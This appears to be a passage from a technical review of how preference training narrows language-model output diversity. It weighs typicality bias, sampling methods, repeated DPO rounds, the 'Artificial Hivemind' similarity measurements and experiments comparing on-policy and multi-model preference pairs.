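The formula doesn't always predict narrowing. If the knife has a reward of 0.2 and chilling has 0, the optimum at β = 0.1 is close to an even split and the match rate falls to 34%. At β = 0.05 it rises to 51% because the knife dominates. Lowering β narrows the output from the start if the reward favours what the model already says, but broadens it first if the reward favours rare answers.

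Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. Kirk and colleagues tried penalties from 0.01 to 1.0, expecting a stronger penalty to keep the model closer to the more diverse SFT model. Responses to the same prompt instead became less diverse as the penalty rose, which is the opposite of what the formula implies, and they did not find out why.

### The typicality-bias argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that rewards usually do favour what the model already says, because annotators like familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people prefer things they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of familiarity, since the model has learned which text is common. Apart from a noise term that cancels out, they write the reward as

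$$r(x,y) = U(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where *U* is how useful the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the second term becomes exp(α log π_ref/β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Together with the π_ref already there, this gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{U(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

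If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole answers. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the share of answers that suggest chilling rises from 60% to 78%, as in the earlier approximation for a temperature of 0.5. This can happen even if annotators don't think chilling is any better than a fan.

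To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, whose annotators rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more helpful one was also more probable under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with a standard error of about 0.07 for each. The more typical response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its advantage in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

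They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, including UltraFeedback and OpenAI's summarisation data, and compared the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under five base models. The chosen response was more probable 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't control for correctness, and good answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so the result for that dataset doesn't measure human taste.

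The HelpSteer result has a similar weakness. When two responses are equally correct, a base model may still give the clearer or better organised one a higher probability, so part of α may measure quality rather than familiarity.

The size of the effect is a second difficulty. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which for 100 tokens is 100 times as large. An α of 0.57 per token is therefore equivalent to about 0.0057 for the whole response. With the penalty of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the power would be 1.11, and the match rate for the onion question would rise only from 46% to 48%. The conversion is rough because HelpSteer's responses vary in length, and a weaker penalty would give a larger power. Still, the estimate of α is much better evidence for the direction of the effect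 than for the claim that typicality bias is a main cause of mode collapse.

### Other causes and how to tell them apart

The timing of the loss also limits what typicality bias can explain. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the Tülu 3 models lost most of their diversity on poems during SFT, which uses no preference labels.

SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, so if the examples are alike, its output will be too. Olmo's Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of its diversity. The Instruct version continued from that narrowed model with about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Because the training method was the same, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, though they can't fully separate this from the effect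 of retraining an already narrow model. The bias that Zhang and colleagues describe may also enter indirectly, because the models that wrote the examples had presumably gone through preference training.

The RL-Zero results support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% of its diversity, so optimising a reward doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. In the Olmo recipe, the reward for Think and Instruct checks whether an answer is verifiably right, so all correct answers get the same score and an annotator's taste has no effect. Even so, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K at this stage, as one way of solving the problems came to dominate. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all the base model's variety but were no better than the base model's, whereas Think's and Instruct's won more than 97% of comparisons with it.

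*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the diversity of individual token predictions and of whole outputs. A single diversity score can therefore hide how each stage affected each kind of diversity.

Chat templates, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, are another possible cause. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the finding that templates reduce diversity. Base models usually see a plain prompt, so some of the gap between them and fine-tuned models may come from the template rather than from the change in the model. The SFT and DPO versions of one model presumably use the same template, so the further drop in diversity that Tülu 3 showed after DPO needs another explanation.

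Karouzos and colleagues tested another aspect of format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell by as much as 32%, but diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task. The narrowness therefore came from the models' learned probabilities rather than from reasoning before answering.

A model's most common answers come from pretraining. In West and Potts's test, "7" was already the base model's most common answer, and fine-tuning made it more common. But all the Olmo versions share one base model, so differences in pretraining can't explain why some kept 93% of their diversity and others kept about a third.

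### Asking for several answers at once

Fine-tuning does not erase the alternatives, because a prompt can bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose such a prompt in a method they call Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee five times, a user asks once for five jokes and the probability of each. They argue that a narrowed model still gives its most typical reply to each prompt, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

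On creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting. On poems, the Tülu 3 model after DPO kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with the method and less than a quarter with ordinary prompting. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't by themselves recover diversity lost in training, but the only such change they tested was skipping the reasoning. The poem result suggests that their conclusion is too strong, although it holds for a developer who keeps sending the same plain prompt.

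The probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for may not be the important part. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting averaged 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. For stories, however, the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so most of the gain came from Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, a prompt asking for all possible answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

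West and Potts saw something similar when they asked for ten random integers in one reply. The fine-tuned models came much closer to using each number equally often, and three of the four larger ones beat the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats, which a truly random sequence contains.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Verbalized Sampling among the ways to construct candidate responses for preference data. Avoiding repeats helps there, since five different answers are more useful than a faithful sample in which four are nearly identical. However, the answers come from a different prompt than the one in the dataset, so they are not quite on-policy. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality declines when one reply contains too many answers, and that smaller models gain less.

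### What happens over several rounds

Many developers repeat the process. The newly trained model writes the next candidates, annotators label them, and the developer trains the model again. The developer may also replace the reference model with the latest version, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the original version.

In the onion example, with fixed rewards and β = 0.1, the first round raises the share of chilling answers from 60% to 83%. Under the second choice, that model becomes the reference, and the second round multiplies its probabilities by the same factors again. This raises the share to 93%, exactly as a single round with half the β would. A third round raises it to 98%, and two responses then match 95% of the time.

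A narrower set of candidates also makes a reward model's mistake harder to correct. In the original model's output, 12% of random pairs contain a chilling answer and a knife answer. This falls to 3% after one round and 0.5% after two. If annotators prefer the knife and the first reward model got this wrong, then after two rounds the developer needs about 190 random pairs to get one label that compares the two answers.

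Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse such loops mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Each round of IPO multiplies a response's reference probability by an exponential of its average win rate against the current pool. The pool can mix on-policy responses with responses from a fixed outside source, and the reference can mix the current model with the original one.

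When a model stops writing poor answers, the average win rates of its good answers differ more, and training then concentrates on the best of them. Suppose *A* beats *B* 70% of the time, and both beat a large group of poor answers 99% of the time. If the poor answers make up 90% of the pool and *A* and *B* 5% each, the average win rates of *A* and *B* differ by only 2 percentage points. If the pool contains only *A* and *B*, in equal numbers, they differ by 20. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single round, assuming that preferences follow a consistent order and are stronger between responses further apart in that order, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

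For the same kind of preferences, they prove that if the reference is always the latest model, the output eventually concentrates on the single top response, whatever share of the candidates comes from other models. If the reference keeps some weight on the original model, the collapse isn't complete, but the top response's share can still come arbitrarily close to 100% when the updates are large or that weight is small. When preferences run in a circle, as in rock paper scissors, the model can instead keep shifting from one response to the next. Small updates and a reference that keeps enough weight on the original model prevent this. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO.

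They checked these results in simulations based on HelpSteer. For each prompt, they took four responses, turned the annotators' ratings into preference probabilities, and applied the update formula 3,000 times, starting with equal probability on each response. In the 4,924 cases with a consistent order, more aggressive updates or a more self-referential setup drove the variety of the output close to zero. The simulations contain no language model, the set of four responses stays fixed, and the annotators' preferences are known exactly.

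We found no study that retrained a real language model over several rounds of preference collection and measured its diversity after each one. The closest evidence comes from Olmo 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, though each stage uses a different method and different data. Instruct regained some of its diversity when its developers trained the narrowed model on answers from more sources, so the losses did not simply accumulate.

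## How alike the repeated answers of deployed models are

Companies rarely release the base versions of their chat models, so outside researchers can seldom measure how much variety fine-tuning removed. They can still send a deployed model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. The answers usually score as very similar, but answers with different ideas often score almost as high, so the scores are weaker evidence of near-copies than they seem.

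### Fifty answers to each of 100 prompts

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled nearly 80 models on 100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers that the same model gave to the same prompt.

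This average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs among the 25 models the paper focuses on, which Jiang and colleagues chose for their size or strength. The figure is 70% for the full list of models, and it varies widely between models.

| Model | Prompts with average similarity above 0.8 | Prompts with average similarity above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88% | 62% |
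| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 87% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 61% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 28% |
| Command R+ | 56% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24% | 1% |

Larger models tend to give more similar answers. In the Qwen2.5 series, the share of prompts with answer similarity above 0.8 rises from 24% for the smallest model to 80% at 32 billion parameters, then dips to 74% at 72 billion. Some of the small models' answers may vary only because they are incoherent.

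Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a prompt, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models.

Paraphrasing a prompt made the answers only slightly less similar. For 30 of the prompts and four paraphrases of each, average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. A dataset that includes several paraphrases of one question may therefore contain much the same answers to each.

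These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones score about the same. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. With the same embedding model, repeated answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805. The researchers accept the measurement but dispute what it means.

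### Min-p at a temperature of 2

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to allow more variety without losing coherence. Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction to 0.1, so if the most likely token has a probability of 50%, min-p drops every token below 5%.

The cut-off makes a high temperature safer, but it also limits the temperature's effect. If the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, a temperature of 2 turns odds of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1. Any token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the most likely token is therefore still excluded.

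With min-p at a temperature of 2, 81% of the similarities were above 0.7 and 61.2% were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that min-p reduced the most extreme repetition but left most of the similarity. They originally added that more general solutions were needed in training.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about the others, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reanalyzed human ratings released by min-p's inventors and found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. In their own tests, rewording the prompt to ask for originality raised the measured diversity.

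The objection to the general conclusion is sound. The result is still useful to a developer choosing settings for a candidate pool, because it shows that this particular combination of min-p and a high temperature leaves most answers to a prompt similar to one another.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

To judge whether 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this too easy a comparison. An answer about a fictional religion and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two answers to the same prompt will score higher, even if their ideas are unrelated.

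Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had shared the answers of 43 open models, which Schaeffer and colleagues sorted in two ways. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to group the answers' embeddings. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assign each answer to one core idea.

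| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

The second row is better evidence because the first uses the same embeddings to form the groups and to measure the distance between them. In either row, a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers are clones.

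The stricter comparison doesn't explain all the similarity. Jiang and colleagues' 61.2% is about twice the 32% in the table and three times the 20%. These ratios are rough because the 61.2% comes from min-p sampling, and because they describe it in the text as a share of response pairs, while the figure's caption refers to averages for each prompt.

If the figures did describe the same pairs, they would give a minimum for how many pairs share an idea. Let *s* be the share of pairs with the same idea, and suppose that all of those score above 0.8, along with 20% of the rest. Then

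$$s + 0.2\,(1 - s) = 0.612, \qquad s \approx 0.52$$

If fewer of the same-idea pairs scored above 0.8, *s* would have to be larger, so at least 52% of pairs share an idea under these assumptions. Using 32% instead of 20% lowers that minimum to 43%. But the 61.2% comes from comparing answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. Answers from one model probably share more phrasing even when their ideas differ, which would lower the minimum further.

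Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether two particular answers share an idea. If one pair of answers to a typical prompt shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the first pair has the higher similarity only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Comparing topics shows the same weakness. The table uses metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models. Claude again identified the ideas, this time in samples of 100 answers per topic.

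| Topic | Average similarity within one model | Average similarity across all models | Answers with the most common idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.85 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Time | 0.85 | 0.70 | 68% |
| Hope | 0.84 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Travel | 0.77 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Nature | 0.79 | 0.60 | 23% |

Metaphors about hope are almost as similar to one another as those about time, but their most common idea accounts for only 24% of answers. Metaphors about travel are less similar to one another than those about hope, even though their ideas are more concentrated.

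An average can't distinguish a large set of near-copies from general resemblance either. Suppose 40 of a model's 50 answers have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.65. The average is 0.81. It would be the same if every pair had a similarity of 0.81, in which case the pool may have no near-copies.

### Time is a river

Readers can check the metaphors about time without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each of their 750 answers compared time to, 15 by hand and the rest with Claude.

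| Comparison | Share of all 750 answers | Share of the 617 answers with a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because 132 answers listed several metaphors. These lists came from only 5 of the 15 models and contain most of the unusual metaphors. Of the 37 different metaphors in the answers, 26 appear only in lists.

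Among the metaphors for time that make a single comparison, two drawn at random make the same comparison 73% of the time. A developer who drew four at random would get only river metaphors 52% of the time, even though the answers come from 15 models.

About 65% of all pairs include a river in both answers, but only 118 of the 280,875 pairs (0.04%) are identical character for character. Even if none of the identical pairs mixed answers from two models, they would make up only 0.6% of same-model pairs. An exact string comparison would therefore miss nearly all of this repetition.

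River metaphors aren't necessarily clones, however, because they can make different points about time, such as that no moment can be kept. Schaeffer and colleagues found 49 different points among the answers that compared time to a river. Whether two of these answers belong in the same clone set depends on whether annotators care more about the image or the point made with it.

Time is also an extreme case: of the 12 topics, it had the highest average similarity within a model and the second-highest concentration on one idea. Jiang and colleagues used time as their main illustration and originally wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. In the answers they shared, 90.2% mention a river and only 3.3% mention weaving.

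In the current version of their paper, dated 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster secondary. This fits the data better, although the limitations section still refers to a river/weaver dichotomy. They also revised the passage on min-p and now list other decoding methods among the remedies they intend to test. The abstract still describes a "pronounced" effect within and between models.

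The argument over the number of clusters matters for counting clone sets, because the count depends heavily on the method. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to each topic's answers and got from 4 to 52 clusters. With one method, raising the minimum cluster size from 5 answers to 50 lowered the typical number of clusters from about 32 to 4.

### How people answer the same prompts

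Neither of these studies has a human baseline. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so people might use it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took their baseline from OpenAssistant2, a public collection of chats in which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the answers. Davey and colleagues selected 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, that had at least three human answers each. They then had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times, with the same settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

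| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

If the prompts forced all answers to be alike, people's answers would be alike too. The human baseline therefore shows that the prompts allow more variety than the models produce. This fills the main gap in the earlier evidence, though for a different set of prompts.

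Comparing one model with several people is somewhat unfair, because one person who answered the same prompt 50 times would probably also repeat themselves. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the similarity between models is still 0.093 higher than between people. Answers from two models were more alike than answers from two people in all 13 languages except Basque.

For preference data, comparing the first two rows of the table is more useful, since most developers choose between sampling one model and sampling several. On each of the 390 prompts, answers from the same model were more similar on average than answers from different models.

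Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison within models using two other embedding models and a measure that doesn't use embeddings. That measure is the share of all the four-character sequences in two answers that appears in both.

| Measure | Same model | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Shared four-character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 |
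| Shared four-character sequences, first 500 characters only | 0.268 | 0.130 |

The gap therefore doesn't depend on one embedding model, but answer length is harder to rule out as a cause. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's averaged 585, and longer texts on the same subject have more chances to overlap. Limiting every answer to its first 500 characters barely changed the gap. But this shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the people's, so it often compared the opening of a model's answer, which may be formulaic, with a person's complete answer.

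With only about three human answers per prompt, the baseline for any single prompt is imprecise, although this should average out over 390 prompts. Volunteers also vary in skill and effort, so some of the variety in their answers may be mistakes or half-finished replies that no developer would want in a candidate pool. Five of the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Davey and colleagues included that text in the comparison. They tested no commercial models and only one combination of temperature and top-p. They also used only one embedding model to compare different models with each other.

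Davey and colleagues also found that models that translate better into a language tend to write less varied answers in it. This fits their results for the Qwen2.5 series, where larger models repeated themselves more. The smallest models sometimes produced nonsense outside English, which counts as variety, but the association remained when the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language. They don't claim that greater skill causes the loss of variety.

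### From similar text to equal value

Cosine similarity is useful for finding candidate approximate clones, but it can't show whether annotators value two responses almost equally, as the definition requires. A developer could look at the most similar pairs first, or flag prompts with an unusually high average similarity. The same cut-off won't work for every prompt, though. For the 15 prompts whose responses Claude sorted by idea, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore merge many distinct ideas for some prompts and almost none for others. Shen and colleagues also applied a cut-off of 0.8 to HH-RLHF, but they used a different embedding model, so the two aren't comparable.

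Human judgements are needed to tell whether annotators value two responses equally. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of responses to 50 of the study's prompts. The annotators often disagreed about which response was better, but this alone doesn't identify clones. A vote can split evenly because all the annotators find the responses equally good, which would make the responses approximate clones, or because half strongly prefer one and half the other. Jiang and colleagues let annotators say whether a preference was strong or weak, which helps to distinguish these cases, but they grouped the pairs by these human ratings and not by text similarity. Their analysis therefore doesn't show how often people treat a pair with a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9 as a tie.

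Reward models aren't a reliable substitute for human annotators, because they can give near-identical answers quite different scores. Jiang and colleagues found that six highly ranked reward models agreed less with average human ratings when the comparison included only responses of similar quality. Part of this decline is a statistical effect, since a correlation usually weakens when the range of scores narrows.

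### Open-ended prompts and the rest

The 79% figure comes from prompts that Jiang and colleagues chose because they allow several good answers, so it is not an estimate for preference datasets in general. They started with English WildChat messages of 15 to 200 characters that people had sent to GPT-4, and left out anything toxic or harmful. GPT-4o then sorted the meaningful questions and requests into 26,070 that allow several good answers and 8,817 that don't. The 100 test prompts came from the first group.

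This leaves out much of what preference datasets contain. HH-RLHF includes long conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a model that refuses such requests may use nearly the same words every time. UltraFeedback includes tasks with one correct answer.

Answers to these other prompts may well be even more alike. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers some of the open-ended prompts had. The average similarity was 0.800 for prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. The difference is small, and GPT-4o had classed the prompts in both groups as open-ended.

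More similar text would not necessarily mean more clones, though, because an incorrect response can differ from a correct one by a single digit.

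## Experiments comparing one model's samples with samples from several

A model's answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so developers who want varied pairs could sample several models. Many developers still sample only one. The developers of the online research agent in *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, had one fine-tuned model attempt each task several times. They paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

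Developers may sample responses only from the model they are training because they already have it, or because, as with Llama 2, its own responses are the most relevant to its training. In experiments, training on a model's own responses has often worked better than training on responses from several models, but not for every model, and not necessarily because its own responses are similar to each other.

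### Three ways to build the pairs

The most detailed comparison comes from Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*. They took 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled new responses, and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. They then used DPO to train three small chat models on pairs built in three ways:

- **Same source.** One model writes five responses, and the pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.
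- **Different sources.** Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct write one response each, and the higher-scoring one is the preferred response.
- **Different sources, fixed winner.** The pairs are the same, but the response from Gemma, the stronger model, is always the preferred one.

Huang and Goyal compared the two responses by token edit distance for the text, reward margin for quality, and the difference in their log-probabilities under the model about to be trained. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval after training. Before training, the win rate was 12.57%.

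| Source of the pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat itself | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 22.36% |
| Gemma only | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 15.89% |
| Mistral only | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 15.49% |
| Gemma and Mistral | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 14.13% |
| Gemma and Mistral, fixed winner | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 13.26% |

Huang and Goyal attribute the result to what the responses in a pair have in common. DPO can teach a model any consistent difference between preferred and rejected responses, even one unrelated to quality. In the fixed-winner pairs, for instance, the preferred responses contained more emojis and bold text. After training on these pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat used both more often, and five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens. Two responses from one model share its tendencies, so when one is clearly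 better, more of the difference between them should be related to quality.

They turned this idea into a score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, *e* is the edit distance and *p* is the log-probability difference. A pair gets a high score if its responses differ clearly in quality but little in other ways. Across the datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The correlations for edit distance (−0.51), log-probability difference (−0.55) and reward margin (0.43) alone were weaker. On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, the average score's correlation with improvement was only 0.20.

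### Similar pairs or the model's own pairs?

Pairs with an average edit distance of 427 tokens are far from identical. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer response, so the longer responses must average at least 427 tokens. Some pairs may be paraphrases, which can have a large edit distance despite sharing a meaning, but the experiment doesn't show that near-copies make good training data.

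Edit distance also doesn't explain the win rates well. Gemma's pairs were closer in wording than Llama-2-7B-Chat's own, yet they produced a much smaller improvement. Pairs from a fourth model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had the same average distance of 427 and led to a win rate of 19.59%. The log-probability difference fits the order of the results better, but it depends on the model being trained. It may therefore reflect whether that model would write the responses itself, as well as how similar they are to each other.

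Another weakness of the comparison between 22.36% and 14.13% is that each same-model pair had the widest reward margin among five samples, while each mixed pair used one sample from each model, however small the margin. In an appendix experiment, Huang and Goyal sampled five responses from each of the two models and chose the mixed pair with the widest margin. This raised the win rate from 14.13% to 16.20%, closing about a quarter of the gap.

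The next table gives the same comparison for all three trained models. For the first two, the outside models are Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, in that order. For Gemma-2B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct replaces Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Model trained | Its own pairs | Pairs from each outside model alone | Mixed pairs, one sample each | Mixed pairs, widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.36% | 15.89%, 15.49% | 14.13% | 16.20% |
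| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.80% | 24.57%, 19.43% | 20.01% | 21.72% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 27.03% | 25.49%, 22.96% | 22.36% | 24.41% |

In every row, the widest-margin mixed pairs scored within 0.6 points of the average of the two outside models alone. Mixing two models therefore made little difference once the selection was similar. The selection still favoured the mixed pairs somewhat, because five responses from each of two models allow 25 mixed pairs, while five from one model allow only 10. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the mixed pairs had about twice the reward margin of the others and still did little better. This fits Huang and Goyal's view that irrelevant differences offset some of the benefit of a wide margin.

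Llama-2-7B-Chat's large improvement probably comes more from training on its own responses than from taking both responses from one model. But not every model did best with its own responses. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest of the three, improved more with Gemma's pairs than with its own, and most with those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which took it to 27.81%.

Huang and Goyal also checked directly for irrelevant differences. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs, and counted the differences in which the preferred response was better on a relevant quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The share was 42% for Llama-2-7B-Chat's own pairs, 40% for the mixed pairs and 38% for each outside model alone. With about 600 differences per dataset, each share has a sampling error of around two points, so this check can't confirm that mixed pairs contain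 more irrelevant differences.

The results for fixed-winner pairs are also less certain than they look. Huang and Goyal report that training on these pairs made models worse. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct started with a win rate of 14.15%, and the main results show it falling to 10.31%. However, the appendix lists 17.79% for the same pair of models and 10.31% for a different pair.

### Choosing closer pairs from the same responses

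A fairer way to test whether closeness helps is to keep the responses fixed and change only which two are paired. Huang and Goyal did this by choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the widest reward margin.

| Source of the responses | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.36% → 22.41% | 22.80% → 24.77% | 27.03% → 28.08% |
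| Mistral | 15.49% → 17.42% | 19.43% → 21.73% | 22.96% → 26.71% |
| Two outside models | 16.20% → 16.82% | 21.72% → 24.53% | 24.41% → 26.14% |

The win rate rose in all nine cases, by 1.8 points on average. This is better evidence for closeness than the first comparison, because the same models wrote the responses before and after the change. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's result with its own responses fell from 16.67% to 16.07%.

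The selected pairs were closer together but differed somewhat less in quality. With Mistral's responses and Llama-2-7B-Chat as the trained model, the average edit distance fell from 526 to 410 tokens and the log-probability difference fell by half, while the reward margin fell by only 16%.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gained almost nothing from reselecting its own responses. Huang and Goyal suspect that most of these responses were already similar, so the widest-margin pairs were close to the best available. They infer this from the small change in distance rather than from a count of near-identical responses.

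### When responses from elsewhere work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about a model's own responses in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models for two rounds with DPO, using either UltraFeedback's original responses or new ones from the model being trained. A single preference model, PairRM, relabelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling standards can't explain the results. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

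| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training in the experiment | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| Own | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
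| Own, then own | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct always gained more from its own responses, and Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback's. A version of Zephyr with only supervised fine-tuning did best when trained on UltraFeedback's responses and then its own.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model hasn't yet learned what good responses look like, so it needs varied examples. In the second, it can already write fairly good responses and benefits more from comparisons between high-quality ones.

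To separate the effect of variety from that of quality, they trained Zephyr on a third set of response pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr.

| Starting point | Gain from UltraFeedback | Gain from Llama-3 responses | Gain from Zephyr's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 12.65 points | 5.41 points | 5.58 points |
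| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 3.00 points | 8.55 points | 12.51 points |

The first row is the best evidence here that variety is valuable in itself, because the more varied responses did better despite their lower quality. But the sets came from different models, so they may also differ in ways other than variety and quality. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback's responses, which could also explain the result in the second row, since it may have had less to learn from a second round on the same kind of data.

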